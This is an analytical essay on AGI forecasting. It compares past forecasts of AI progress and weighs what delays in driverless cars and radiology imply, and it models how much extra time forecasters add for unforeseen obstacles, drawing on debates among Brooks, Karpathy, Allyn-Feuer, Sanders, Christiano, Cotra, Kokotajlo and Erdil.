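The errors differed by group. The public generally expected the slowest progress, and superforecasters and experts also underestimated how fast most AI capabilities would advance. Conference researchers apparently expected progress in mathematics decades too late. The AI Digest respondents were close on benchmarks but underestimated revenue. The scenario in *AI 2027* was somewhat too fast overall, and company leaders' forecasts were too fast by a factor of up to three.

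Forecasts of benchmarks and forecasts of AGI can go wrong for different reasons, so the experts' AGI dates may not be far too late even though the benchmark dates were. Applying the LiveCodeBench ratio of 0.02 to the 24 years between spring 2026 and 2050 would mean that AGI arrived by late 2026, which it hasn't.

One reason is that AGI, unlike a high benchmark score, requires a complete set of abilities. If a job requires twenty abilities, and AI acquires nineteen of them ten years early but the twentieth on time, AI still can't do the whole job any earlier than forecast. Benchmarks tend to test abilities that are easy to measure. RE-Bench tasks, for example, have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves many parallel tasks and millions of lines of code.

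Someone can therefore expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect AGI to arrive late. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks slightly better than people who expected such machines sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was also uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks, so neither result shows whose AGI dates are more reliable.

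AI revenue is harder for skeptics to dismiss than test scores, because customers pay for useful work. Even people who expected human-level machines by 2030 underestimated revenue by half. But revenue can grow quickly while AI does only a small share of all work, and the lack of large effects on GDP and jobs suggests that this is happening now.

The mathematics results should matter most to forecasters whose reasoning now looks wrong. Some LEAP panelists doubted that AI could solve a Millennium problem without a new architecture. If they expected AGI to be late for the same reason, they should now move their dates earlier or find another reason. The panel's median of 2050 doesn't reflect any such change, because it dates from spring 2026, months before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution.

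## Does the delay of driverless cars show that AGI is far off?

Skeptics who distrust benchmark scores can point to driverless cars, where AI had to get from impressive demonstrations to paid work on public roads. They argue that driving is easier than the full range of human work, and driverless cars have taken much longer than their builders promised, so AGI should take longer still.

The conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, because a harder project can finish first if it gets more money or uses a better method. The argument's best-known defenders fill this gap in different ways.

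### Brooks: AGI must be able to drive

In 2019 Brooks argued that AGI can't arrive before a car that can drive anywhere, because AGI should be able to drive at least as well as a person. Urmson had forecast that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that AGI was at least that far off, and probably much further, since he thought driving required far less than general intelligence. He had given 2200 as his date for AGI in a survey of 18 people for a book by Martin Ford, where the average answer was 2099. He later moved his date to 2300.

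Several commenters suggested easier ways to get driverless cars, such as putting beacons in the road. Brooks replied that these were irrelevant because AGI includes the ability to drive on ordinary roads, so avoiding that problem doesn't bring AGI any closer.

His logic holds if the definition of AGI includes driving, but some definitions don't. LEAP's definition covers only non-physical tasks, so a system could meet it without being able to drive.

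Urmson's figure of 30 to 50 years is weaker evidence, because he was estimating when driverless cars would be widespread and expected small deployments much sooner. AGI requires the ability to drive, but it could arrive long before driverless cars are common. Brooks insisted that Urmson meant Level 5 driving was that far away. Even if he did, he was forecasting cars built by the methods he knew. If somebody builds AGI sooner by another method, it will be able to drive, and the forecasts for both driving and AGI will have been too late.

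Researchers have begun to test general-purpose models as drivers. *Scientists Download Frontier AI Model Into Self-Driving Car Let It Loose* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an attempt to have such models drive a Toyota Corolla around a course. Even a perfect lap would be much easier than driving in traffic.

Brooks has since used the cars more as a warning about hype. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) quotes him comparing the earlier hubris about driverless cars with the belief in 2023 that ChatGPT was a step toward imminent AGI. In January 2026 he gave a separate reason for doubting language models, saying that they produce something that sounds like an answer whether or not it is true. He expected them to need elaborate controls, though he saw "real progress" in coding assistants.

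### Karpathy: the march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In October 2025 he told Patel that many of his intuitions about AI came from those five years. Around 2014 he had taken a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car and thought the product was very close.

He now finds demonstrations unimpressive because he thinks each additional "nine" of reliability takes the same amount of work. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% of the time has two. Tesla gained two or three nines while he was there. According to Fortune (2025), he said in the same interview that AGI was at least a decade away.

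At Tesla's pace, each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes 20 to 30 months. If AI does a job correctly 90% of the time and customers need 99.999%, adding the other four nines would take about seven to ten years.

But if each nine takes the same amount of work, steady work produces exponential improvement, because each nine makes failures ten times rarer. How long AGI takes then depends on how long each nine takes. Suppose, for illustration, that the length of task an AI can complete at a fixed success rate doubles every four months. If failures occur at random during a task, the failure rate per hour halves every four months, and a nine takes about 13 months. That would be roughly twice as fast as Tesla's progress.

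### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the most detailed version of the argument. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote it for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. In 2016, Allyn-Feuer had correctly predicted that Level 4 cars would not be a commercial product by 2021, reasoning that they would meet many unusual situations.

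They define "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labor, which they set at $25 an hour. An AI as intelligent as a person but much more expensive would not count. They think AI may well reach important milestones by 2043 and that transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

They list ten conditions and give each a probability that assumes success at the earlier ones.

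| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Good robots are cheap and plentiful | 60% | 2.3% |
| There are enough chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
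| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss driving under their first condition. They call it "child's play" compared with AGI and point out that people have taught orangutans, rats and goldfish to drive in a basic way. They list 31 forecasts of driverless cars made since 1940, grading 27 as overoptimistic and four as undecided. Eight of the 31 are Musk's, so the list has some of the same bias as Brooks's list of executives. They cite slow progress on driverless cars, walking robots, medical scans and a simulated worm as their reason for not putting the probability of the first condition much above 60%.

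The evidence from driverless cars therefore has little effect on the final probability. If the first condition were certain, that probability would rise only from 0.4% to 0.67%.

The essay's explanation of the delay is more useful than its list of forecasts. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned by playing 44 million games in nine hours, because a computer can simulate a game perfectly and determine immediately who won. Driving provides no such quick feedback, so companies had to run large fleets for years. This explanation fits AI's rapid progress since then in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected much more trouble with jobs such as summer camp counselor, for which there is little training data.

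In a discussion of the essay, Sanders also used driving to support the second condition, that AGIs can learn faster than people. Christiano objected that the essay already had two other explanations for the slow progress of driverless cars, inadequate algorithms and too little computing power. If either held the cars back, their delay is weak evidence of how fast AI would learn once both problems were solved.

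### What correlation does to the product

Multiplying ten probabilities is valid if each one is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Such probabilities are hard to estimate because fast progress in AI would make several of the technical steps easier at once.

Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of five technical steps has a 90% chance of success if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five chances together gives 3%. But the chance that all five succeed is about 30%, because they all succeed 59% of the time if progress is fast and almost never if it is slow. A forecaster who allowed for this would give the first step 50%, the second 82% if the first succeeds, and each later step about 90% if all the earlier ones succeed, since each success is evidence that progress is fast.

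Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were aware of the problem. They say their 46% for chips and power would be much lower if they hadn't assumed that the earlier steps succeed. They also assumed that AGI would make war and regulation more likely, which lowers the product. Whether they adjusted enough is a matter of judgment. If each of their five technical steps had an 80% chance and their other estimates stayed the same, the total would be 12%.

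Christiano also doubted that every condition was necessary. Very efficient algorithms would need fewer chips, and a very capable AI could manage with clumsier robots. His analogy was adding five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below its average. The chance that all five are above average is one in 32, but the chance that their sum is above average is one in two.

Sanders replied that the essay multiplies conditional probabilities. That answers the objection about correlation but not Christiano's, because even a correct probability that all ten conditions hold underestimates the chance of AGI if AGI could arrive without some of them. But the essay averages over a wide range of computing needs when estimating costs and chip supply, so Christiano's criticism applies to only part of the list.

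### How driving differs from other work

Christiano also rejected the premise that driving is an easy problem for AI. Driving feels easy to us because evolution made people excellent at perceiving their surroundings and reacting quickly, but for a machine it may be at least as hard as engineering or science. This idea is called Moravec's paradox, after the same Hans Moravec who expected human-level computers by 2010. The goldfish that learned to drive are an example, since goldfish can't do algebra. AI solved important open problems in mathematics before it could drive on any road, so difficulty with driving evidently does not prevent advanced intellectual work.

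Radiology is a better example for skeptics, because reading scans is mental work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders found that American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms for radiology, but radiologists were still in short supply worldwide. Part of the trouble was that the algorithms struggled with rare conditions, as driverless cars did with rare situations. Radiologists also spend much of their time explaining their findings to other doctors, and an algorithm's accuracy on scans doesn't measure whether it can do that.

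Another difference is that most workers have time to catch their mistakes. Christiano pointed out that software engineers can test their code, while drivers must make a long series of quick decisions that they can't take back. If an AI does 90% of its work correctly and tests catch 90% of its errors, only 1% of the work contains an uncaught error. The tests therefore raise reliability from 90% to 99% without any improvement in the AI.

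Karpathy thinks that important software resembles driving more than this implies, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel agreed that errors could add up quickly. He estimated that human drivers make one mistake every seven years, and noted that a coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make a mistake much sooner, because it writes code constantly. The need for very high reliability will probably delay AI much more in some jobs than in others.

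Cars also have to carry their own computers, which limits the size of the AI models they can run. A commenter estimated that Tesla's 36-watt self-driving chip reduces a car's range by less than 1%, but that ten times as much computing would reduce it by about 6%, and a hundred times as much by almost two-thirds. Models in data centers don't have this limit. Patel added that a car also needs a small model because it has to react quickly. Karpathy roughly agreed, although he expected speed to matter for office work too once AI does a lot of it.

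Patel also suggested that much of the delay came from having to give cars basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. Putting AI to work in a new field might then be like taking a finished driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this the newer models already have, because they still make mistakes and have gaps.

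Software should also be easier to deploy than driverless cars. To serve more passengers, a company has to buy cars and get permits, while copying a program costs very little. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". But he expects AI in other fields to face lawsuits, insurance problems and public resistance like that of the protesters who disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on them.

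### Christiano's challenge

Christiano asked Allyn-Feuer and Sanders how likely cars were to drive at a human level within ten years, and how this related to their AGI forecast. He defined human level as matching a tourist in a random American city, with a similar balance of speed and safety, and put the probability at perhaps 80%. He argued that if they thought such cars were likely, the difficulty of driving was poor evidence against AGI within 20 years. If they thought them unlikely, others could check that prediction and adjust their trust in the AGI forecast.

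Sanders answered part of the question. He was more than 99% sure that the tourist was better in 2023, and 75% sure that the tourist would still be better in 2030. He gave no figure for ten years ahead. He said which outcomes would change his AGI forecast, and in which direction, but not by how much.

| Outcome | Sanders's AGI forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cars and trucks still need drivers in 2043 | Much lower | Too early to tell |
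| Driverless taxis still struggle with crowded parking lots and rare situations in 2030 | Lower | They still struggle |
| Taxis are widespread in the US by 2030 but rare worldwide, and few people own a driverless car | Unchanged | Plausible at Waymo's current pace |
| Cars are better than people by many measures in 2030, not only crashes | Higher | Waymo has fewer injury crashes but needs remote staff |
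| Cars quickly learn new places and rules, and spread to all countries by 2030 | Much higher | Waymo added ten US cities in ten months, all in mapped zones |

Two incidents in September 2026 show the kind of trouble Sanders had in mind. *Bumbling Cybercab Gets Trapped in Hotel Parking Lot* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Tesla taxi that couldn't find its way out of the lot and left its passenger where he had started. *Journalist Alarmed When His Waymo Barges Into Path of Presidential Motorcade* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a Waymo car held up police who were clearing the road. These two incidents don't show how common such failures are.

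A complete answer to Christiano would assign a probability to every combination of outcomes. For example, a hypothetical skeptic might give human-level driving by 2033 a 60% chance and AGI by 2043 a 10% chance.

| | AGI by 2043 | No AGI by 2043 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level driving by 2033 | 9% | 51% | 60% |
| No human-level driving by 2033 | 1% | 39% | 40% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

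If the cars succeed, this skeptic's probability of AGI rises to 9/60, or 15%. If they fail, it falls to 1/40, or 2.5%. The average of these two figures, weighted by the 60% and 40% chances of success and failure, must equal the original 10%.

A skeptic who puts the chance of AGI at 10% can't consistently say that the failure of driverless cars would lower it to 5% but their success would leave it unchanged. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, would be 8%, so the skeptic should already be saying 8%. Anyone who lowers their AGI forecast each time the cars are delayed has to raise it if the cars succeed.

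There is also a limit to how much the success of driverless cars can raise the probability of AGI. The new probability can't exceed the original one divided by the probability that the cars succeed. A skeptic who gave AGI 10% and the cars 80% could go no higher than 12.5%, while one who gave AGI 10% and the cars 20% might have to go as high as 50%. Sanders gave human-level driving by 2030 about a 25% chance. With the essay's 0.4% for AGI, success by that date would raise his forecast to 1.6% at most.

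Someone can learn from the delay of driverless cars and still take early AGI seriously, as Christiano did. In July 2023, he decided that he should have given his losing bet on the cars about a 30% chance. At the same time, he gave a 30% chance to transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert.

He had looked into driverless cars only briefly before giving his figure for them, but had spent thousands of hours thinking about AI. People in the car industry had thought 30% was too high, whereas the AGI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low. If expert opinion is as informative as his lost bet suggested, this difference is a reason to expect AGI to be delayed less than driverless cars were. It is a weak reason, though, because he chose which researchers to respect. Judging by his comments in November 2026, he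 would now give a figure well above 30% for AGI.

### What Waymo's expansion changes

Some of the evidence from 2023 has since reversed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that year that nobody was better placed to judge driverless cars than the companies and their investors, many of whom were giving up. They cited Waymo's valuation of only $30 billion, but Hong reports that its backers have since valued it at $126 billion. They also wrote that Waymo had not reached human-level performance after 14 years, but its cars now have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas.

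This success should not change their 60% estimate for algorithms very much, because they wrote in a footnote that commercial success for driverless cars this decade would not surprise them. The success matters more for their 16% estimate for affordable computing, which was their lowest.

They had estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second. If driving takes 1% of the brain, a computer of similar efficiency would need at least 10^18 operations per second to drive. Christiano pointed out that existing cars used about 10^14, 10,000 times less, so their success would suggest that the estimate for AGI was much too high. Sanders called this an excellent argument but resisted it, because the cars learned slowly and could not handle heavy snow or unmapped roads. He thought that driving well anywhere might take far more of the brain than driving in a mapped city.

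Each new city that Waymo serves weakens this defense, although the cars still depend on maps. Sanders also said that cutting their estimate of how much computing the brain does by a factor of ten to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. The final probability would still be only 0.65% to 0.9%, mostly because of the other conditions and not because of the cars' record.

Karpathy objected that driverless cars were few, uneconomical and dependent on remote staff. Waymo has grown quickly since then, but it is still unprofitable and still relies on remote staff. Karpathy won't consider driverless cars finished until people no longer need driving licenses. They are far from meeting that standard, but the standard measures how widely a technology has spread rather than when it first works.

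The delay of driverless cars is still a reason to doubt dates based on good demonstrations, especially for work where feedback is slow and mistakes can do serious harm. It also suggests modestly lengthening AGI forecasts. Brin's target and Christiano's 2016 bet had delay ratios of about 1.5, which would turn a four-year AGI forecast into roughly six years. Musk's 2015 promise had a ratio of at least 5, which would turn the same forecast into 20 years or more, but he was announcing a target. A skeptic who thinks AGI is 50 years away needs a different argument, such as evidence that current AI lacks an ability nobody knows how to supply.

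## How much time to add for obstacles nobody has named

In November 2023 Ajeya Cotra (of the funder Open Philanthropy), Daniel Kokotajlo (then at OpenAI) and Ege Erdil (of the research group Epoch) debated how much delay to expect for AGI itself. Each had spent hundreds of hours on the question. They estimated when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

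Part of the gap came from how much each of them allowed for unknown unknowns. Habryka asked whether the forecasts allowed for regulation and companies slowing down out of caution. Erdil, judging by the context, answered that such things could matter, but that he generally assumed "there could be a lot of factors I'm missing".

### Adding years or multiplying them

Cotra seems to have been the first to object that Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for Hofstadter's law, although Habryka's summary credits the objection to Erdil. Erdil said the objection applied to Cotra's forecast too. Kokotajlo replied that they both seemed to treat the law as a multiplier that could add decades, whereas he thought it was more like "add three years". Someone, probably Erdil, answered that he would multiply for any project, not only AGI, unless he had a strong field-specific reason to add.

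If T is the original estimate in years, the two rules are:

additive: T + a

multiplicative: m × T

| Original estimate | Add 3 years | Multiply by 1.5 | Multiply by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| 20 years | 23 | 30 | 40 |

Adding *a* years to an estimate of *T* years gives the same result as multiplying it by *m* when *T* = *a* / (*m* − 1). If we add three years, the rules agree at an estimate of 3 years for a doubling and 6 years for a factor of 1.5. The choice hardly matters for an estimate of four years, which becomes seven years if we add three, six if we multiply by 1.5 and eight if we double it. It matters a great deal for an estimate of twenty years, which becomes 23, 30 or 40 years under the same three rules.

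Kokotajlo added time because he thought the planning fallacy affects forecasts made by imagining a series of steps, but not forecasts made by extending a trend. Nobody who extends the long-run growth in computing power halves its slope to allow for Hofstadter's law. He thought forecasts of AGI within a few years relied mostly on imagined steps and longer forecasts relied more on trends, so he multiplied only the short ones. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, two years away, "but things take longer than I expect, so I double it", which gave him 2027. He was open to adding a few more years but found adding 15 very implausible.

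His position amounts to a third rule:

m × s + t

Here s is the part of the wait that comes from imagined steps, and t is the part that comes from a trend. If s is three years and m is 2, the rule adds three years no matter how long t is. Either adding or multiplying can therefore be right, depending on how much of the forecast comes from imagined steps.

Kokotajlo's median was already double his first guess, so a skeptic who doubled it again would get four times that guess. Cotra's median was 6.5 times Kokotajlo's first guess, and Erdil's was 20 times.

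Cotra argued that any doubt about a four-year forecast lengthens it, because it has so little room to shrink. When asked why the same wasn't true of a twenty-year forecast, she said it might be, but that large, difficult changes to a whole society have happened within twenty years far more often than within four. That is a sensible outside view of how fast society changes. But the question was when AI could do the jobs, not when employers would use it, and the first demonstration of a capability can come quickly, as it did with Fermi's reactor.

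She also cited Christiano's lost bet on driverless cars as a warning against assuming that something is only a few years away because one can see how to do it. Kokotajlo admitted to a similar mistake. He had expected at least one AI company to pursue the fastest route to AGI enthusiastically, and none had. He thought this pushed back his forecast for AGI by a few years, but it didn't change his view of how much computing power AGI would need.

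### What ordinary delay can explain

A single multiplier hides how much projects vary, so it is better to give the delay ratio a probability distribution. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve, which makes a ratio of twice the median as likely as one of half the median. Suppose, for illustration, that the original estimate is 4 years and that the ratio has a median of 1.5 and a log standard deviation of 0.6. The median wait is then 6 years, and the chance of success within t years is:

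Φ( ln(t / 6) / 0.6 )

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value.

| Years allowed | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 25% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 98% |
| 40 | 99.9% |

This model gives a 32% chance of a ratio above 2, whereas only one in five nuclear projects was that late. Even so, the chance of a ratio above 10 is less than one in a thousand. Ordinary delay therefore can't explain going from an estimate of 4 years to a median of 40, so anyone who does so must have a different view of the task.

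Cotra and Kokotajlo both relied on models that estimate how much computing power AGI needs and when somebody will have that much. Erdil was less confident in them. He gave a 50% chance that, looking back after 30 years, he would find such a model had captured most of what mattered. If he were sure of that, he said, he would more or less agree with Cotra. If the models were wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

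The median hardly changes if the current approach has a small chance of failing, but it becomes much later as that chance nears one half. The next table combines the 6-year median above with different probabilities that the current approach can reach AGI, assuming that no other approach would do so for decades.

| Chance that the current approach can work | Overall median wait |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6 years |
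| 90% | 6.5 years |
| 70% | 8.4 years |
| 60% | 10.7 years |
| 55% | 13.4 years |
| Below 50% | Depends entirely on what replaces it |

In this model, two people with medians of 13 and 40 years could differ by only about five percentage points on whether the current approach will work. Medians can therefore make a disagreement look much larger than it is, so it helps to compare probabilities for a fixed date too. For AGI by 2027, Kokotajlo gave 50%, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%.

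Erdil's figures are slightly inconsistent. If he gave the models a 50% chance of being right, and would have agreed with Cotra if they were, he should have put at least 10% on AGI by 2027. The difference is small, though, and nobody had defined AGI precisely for that question.

He also gave a one-in-three chance that automating remote jobs would take more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance that it would take more than 175. A lognormal distribution with those figures and a 40-year median has a log standard deviation of about 1.5 to 1.75, compared with 0.6 above. Kokotajlo asked why the engineering should take 30 more years after 2030 rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that his numbers were the betting odds he would accept, based on intuition. That answer is candid, but it gives others nothing they can compare with the record of past projects.

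### Reasons to expect a longer delay for AGI

People don't agree on what counts as AGI. Erdil expected the term to become increasingly meaningless as systems met some definitions but not others, for example by passing as human in casual conversation while being unable to do an ordinary job. Driverless cars and fusion have the same problem. A vague goal makes a forecast hard to score, which choosing one criterion solves, but it doesn't make the work take longer.

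A demanding criterion does take longer to meet, and 99% of remote jobs is a demanding one. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, 2025) reported that the best AI agent could automate 2.5% of a set of remote projects in October 2025. AI does much better on shorter tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), workers judged how well AI did text-based tasks from their jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

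If the trend continues, they expect 88–97% success on most text-based tasks by 2030, at barely acceptable quality. Near-perfect success, or similar success at superior quality, would take several more years. The odds of success rose from about 1.5 to 2.3 over those five quarters. If they kept growing at the same rate, AI would reach 99% success in about 2036. That is close to Cotra's median, but only by coincidence, since success on short written tasks is not the same as replacing workers. If a forecast already includes this slow finish, adding time for it under unknown unknowns would count it twice.

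Missing ideas are a better reason for a large discount. Erdil and Cotra's main candidate was transfer, the ability to learn skills very different from those in the training data. Cotra expected AI to resemble a grizzly bear, which is born with instincts for catching salmon. The AI would be good at coding because its developers had trained it to code, but it would learn new kinds of work more slowly than a person. She thought such an AI could still greatly speed up AI research. Erdil thought poor transfer would keep AI from replacing people in much of the economy.

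Cotra, judging by the context, proposed testing whether an AI trained on other kinds of video game could become decent at its first first-person shooter after about an hour of play. Erdil said he would move substantially toward her view if one could. There has since been partial evidence from other games. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on Cotra's blog Planned Obsolescence, reports that one of Anthropic's models finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after months of play, and that a newer one finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June. Both took far longer than the proposed test allows, and both games are old and well documented. But Erdil now expects AIs to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games store, by next year (Patel, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

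Skeptics can apply this reason consistently. NIF's planners thought they understood how the capsules would behave, and their delay ratios were about 3. SpaceX, which needed no new physics, was typically late by a factor of two to four for other reasons. A ratio of 3 would turn a 4-year estimate into 12 years. One laser is too little evidence to set the size of the discount, but the comparison suggests that an unexpected scientific problem could explain Cotra's median more easily than Erdil's.

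The third reason is that AGI would have extraordinary consequences. Erdil was generally skeptical of arguments for wild conclusions. Kokotajlo thought this skepticism was a worse guide to the truth than models and debate. Erdil replied that a bettor who disagrees with the market should still defer to it somewhat, because their own model may be wrong.

That supports some humility, but an invention's consequences are weak evidence of how hard it is to build. Fission had extraordinary consequences, and the first reactor still took less than four years. The reason is stronger when the forecast is about the consequences themselves. Habryka also asked when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy. That requires about ten doublings and new power plants to supply the energy. Erdil said that his skepticism affected his answer about jobs less than his answer about energy.

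Extraordinary consequences could also lead governments or companies to deliberately slow AI down. In 2023 Kokotajlo assumed they would delay it by no more than a year, though he hoped for a longer delay. A skeptic who expects a long pause should state that forecast separately, because it is about politics.

### Reasons to expect a shorter delay

AI forecasters can extend measured curves, and Farmer and Lafond found little bias in doing so for technology costs. The difficulty is knowing which curve leads to AGI and how high it has to go. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Its authors now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If U is today's uplift, U* the uplift at which the automated coder arrives, and D the time in which U − 1 doubles, the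 wait is:

D × log₂[ (U* − 1) / (U − 1) ]

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift above 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the wait would be 33 months, so a large error in the starting point adds just one year. An error in the doubling time matters more because it changes the whole wait proportionally.

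The choice of curve can also change the result. A critic quoted by Second Thoughts noted that uplift had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted by then, and that the scenario's 65% grade came mainly from benchmark scores and data centers. A reply pointed out that AI companies' revenue had been at 80% of the prediction but had since exceeded it.

The people who built this model still add time to its forecasts for what it might leave out. Lifland did the same in 2025, when an earlier model's forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, was December 2028. His own median was 2030. Taking 2030 as mid-2030 and counting from April 2025, his wait was about 1.4 times as long as the model's. In August 2026 he was glad he had made the adjustment. Three months later he and his colleagues expected AI that could replace the best human researchers in 2027. If they are right, the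 earlier model's date was already too late, and his adjustment made the forecast worse.

Brendan Halstead lowered probabilities instead of multiplying years. He reduced the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, and its nearly 90% chance by January 2035 to 80%. This raised the chance of missing the first date by a third and roughly doubled the chance of missing the second. That is a reasonable way to treat unforeseen obstacles, because they are most likely to matter if AI is already late. Until recently, the group's own model left out at least one such obstacle, the time needed to retrain an AI after researchers find a better algorithm.

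Growing investment is the second reason for a smaller discount. In 2023 AI companies could still obtain far more computing power by spending more. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI could do the remote jobs within the three or four years before such increases became difficult, while Kokotajlo thought it was more likely than not. After that, companies would need new chip factories and data centers, which take longer to build, so investment shortens the wait only while it can keep growing quickly. The same reasoning explains why fusion slowed when its budget fell, so applying it to AI is consistent. But driverless-car companies also attracted a great deal of money and still ran late.

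The most distinctive reason is that AI can speed up AI research. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but a rocket doesn't help anyone design the next rocket. If AI makes a share p of the remaining work s times faster, the wait becomes:

T × (1 − p + p / s)

METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That speedup would cut the 6-year median above to 3.5 years if it applied to all the work, or to 4.8 years if it applied to half.

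The main dispute now is how much of the work AI speeds up. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepts METR's findings but points out that they concern only AI research. People with long timelines usually argue that AI also needs data from other fields, which better AI researchers can't easily collect. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues found that AI would be able to replace all human researchers by the end of 2027 if progress just continued at its recent pace. A forecaster who extends that pace and then divides the wait by 1.7 counts the help from AI twice, because the recent pace already includes it.

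In 2023 Kokotajlo guessed that OpenAI's research could go something like ten times faster if it had AI engineers who thought at ten times human speed. Habryka doubted that engineering was what limited progress, and Cotra said "10x is a lot". METR's estimate is well below tenfold, but 2026 systems can't yet do everything Kokotajlo imagined.

### How the participants' expectations turned out

Erdil said that if his median was right, AI systems might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and individual AI companies might earn about $30 billion a year in ten. AI reached the gold standard after 20 months, in July 2025, a delay ratio of about 0.3. Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion in September 2026, less than three years after the dialogue, so the ratio for revenue is below 0.3.

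Applying the same ratio to Erdil's 40 years would give about 13, the same as Cotra's median. In early 2025 he shortened his estimate only to 30 years, because AI had become useful and good at reasoning faster than he expected, but was improving only about as fast as he expected at staying coherent over long tasks and acting independently. These last two abilities matter more for replacing workers than winning a mathematics medal does, so he had good reason not to shorten everything by the same factor.

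Cotra also underestimated technical progress. Around the time of the dialogue, she began funding tests of AI agents on tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours, and she expected AI to nearly master them in two to three years. By early 2025, AI seemed likely to do so in half that time. In January 2026, she predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of 24 hours, at a 50% success rate, by the end of the year. The best measured figure was then about five hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it had reached about 12 hours by early March. Counted in doublings, that was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year, though the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours.

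She was too optimistic about products. In 2023 she said AI products had only just become as good as she had once imagined they would be in 2021. She had also expected AI to be able to book flights and restaurants before it could do coding tasks lasting over an hour, but the coding came first. In January 2026 she gave an 80% chance that AI would be able to organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year. By August she couldn't tell whether any AI could do it, while several systems already had perfect scores at the Olympiad. Planned Obsolescence found that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but was only roughly on schedule in logistics. Planning a party is closer to ordinary office work than proving theorems is. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also includes AI's struggles to run a business in its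 evidence.

Kokotajlo sketched a fast scenario for 2024 to 2026 and asked how each stage would change everyone's probability of AGI by 2027.

| If this happened | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario starts | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can use a screen and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Late 2024: the model becomes a popular general assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
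| Early 2025: a bigger model plays some new games decently at once | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Late 2025: millions of people treat AI as a coworker | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does nearly all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Late 2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The three disagreed much less about the evidence than about their starting odds. Between the first row and late 2025, Kokotajlo's odds rose ninefold, Cotra's twelvefold and Erdil's nearly sevenfold. Erdil's big jump in early 2026 depended on how he interpreted that stage. He said he might raise his probability only slightly if AI could do the research but not the rest of a company's work. Tadepalli drew the same distinction three years later.

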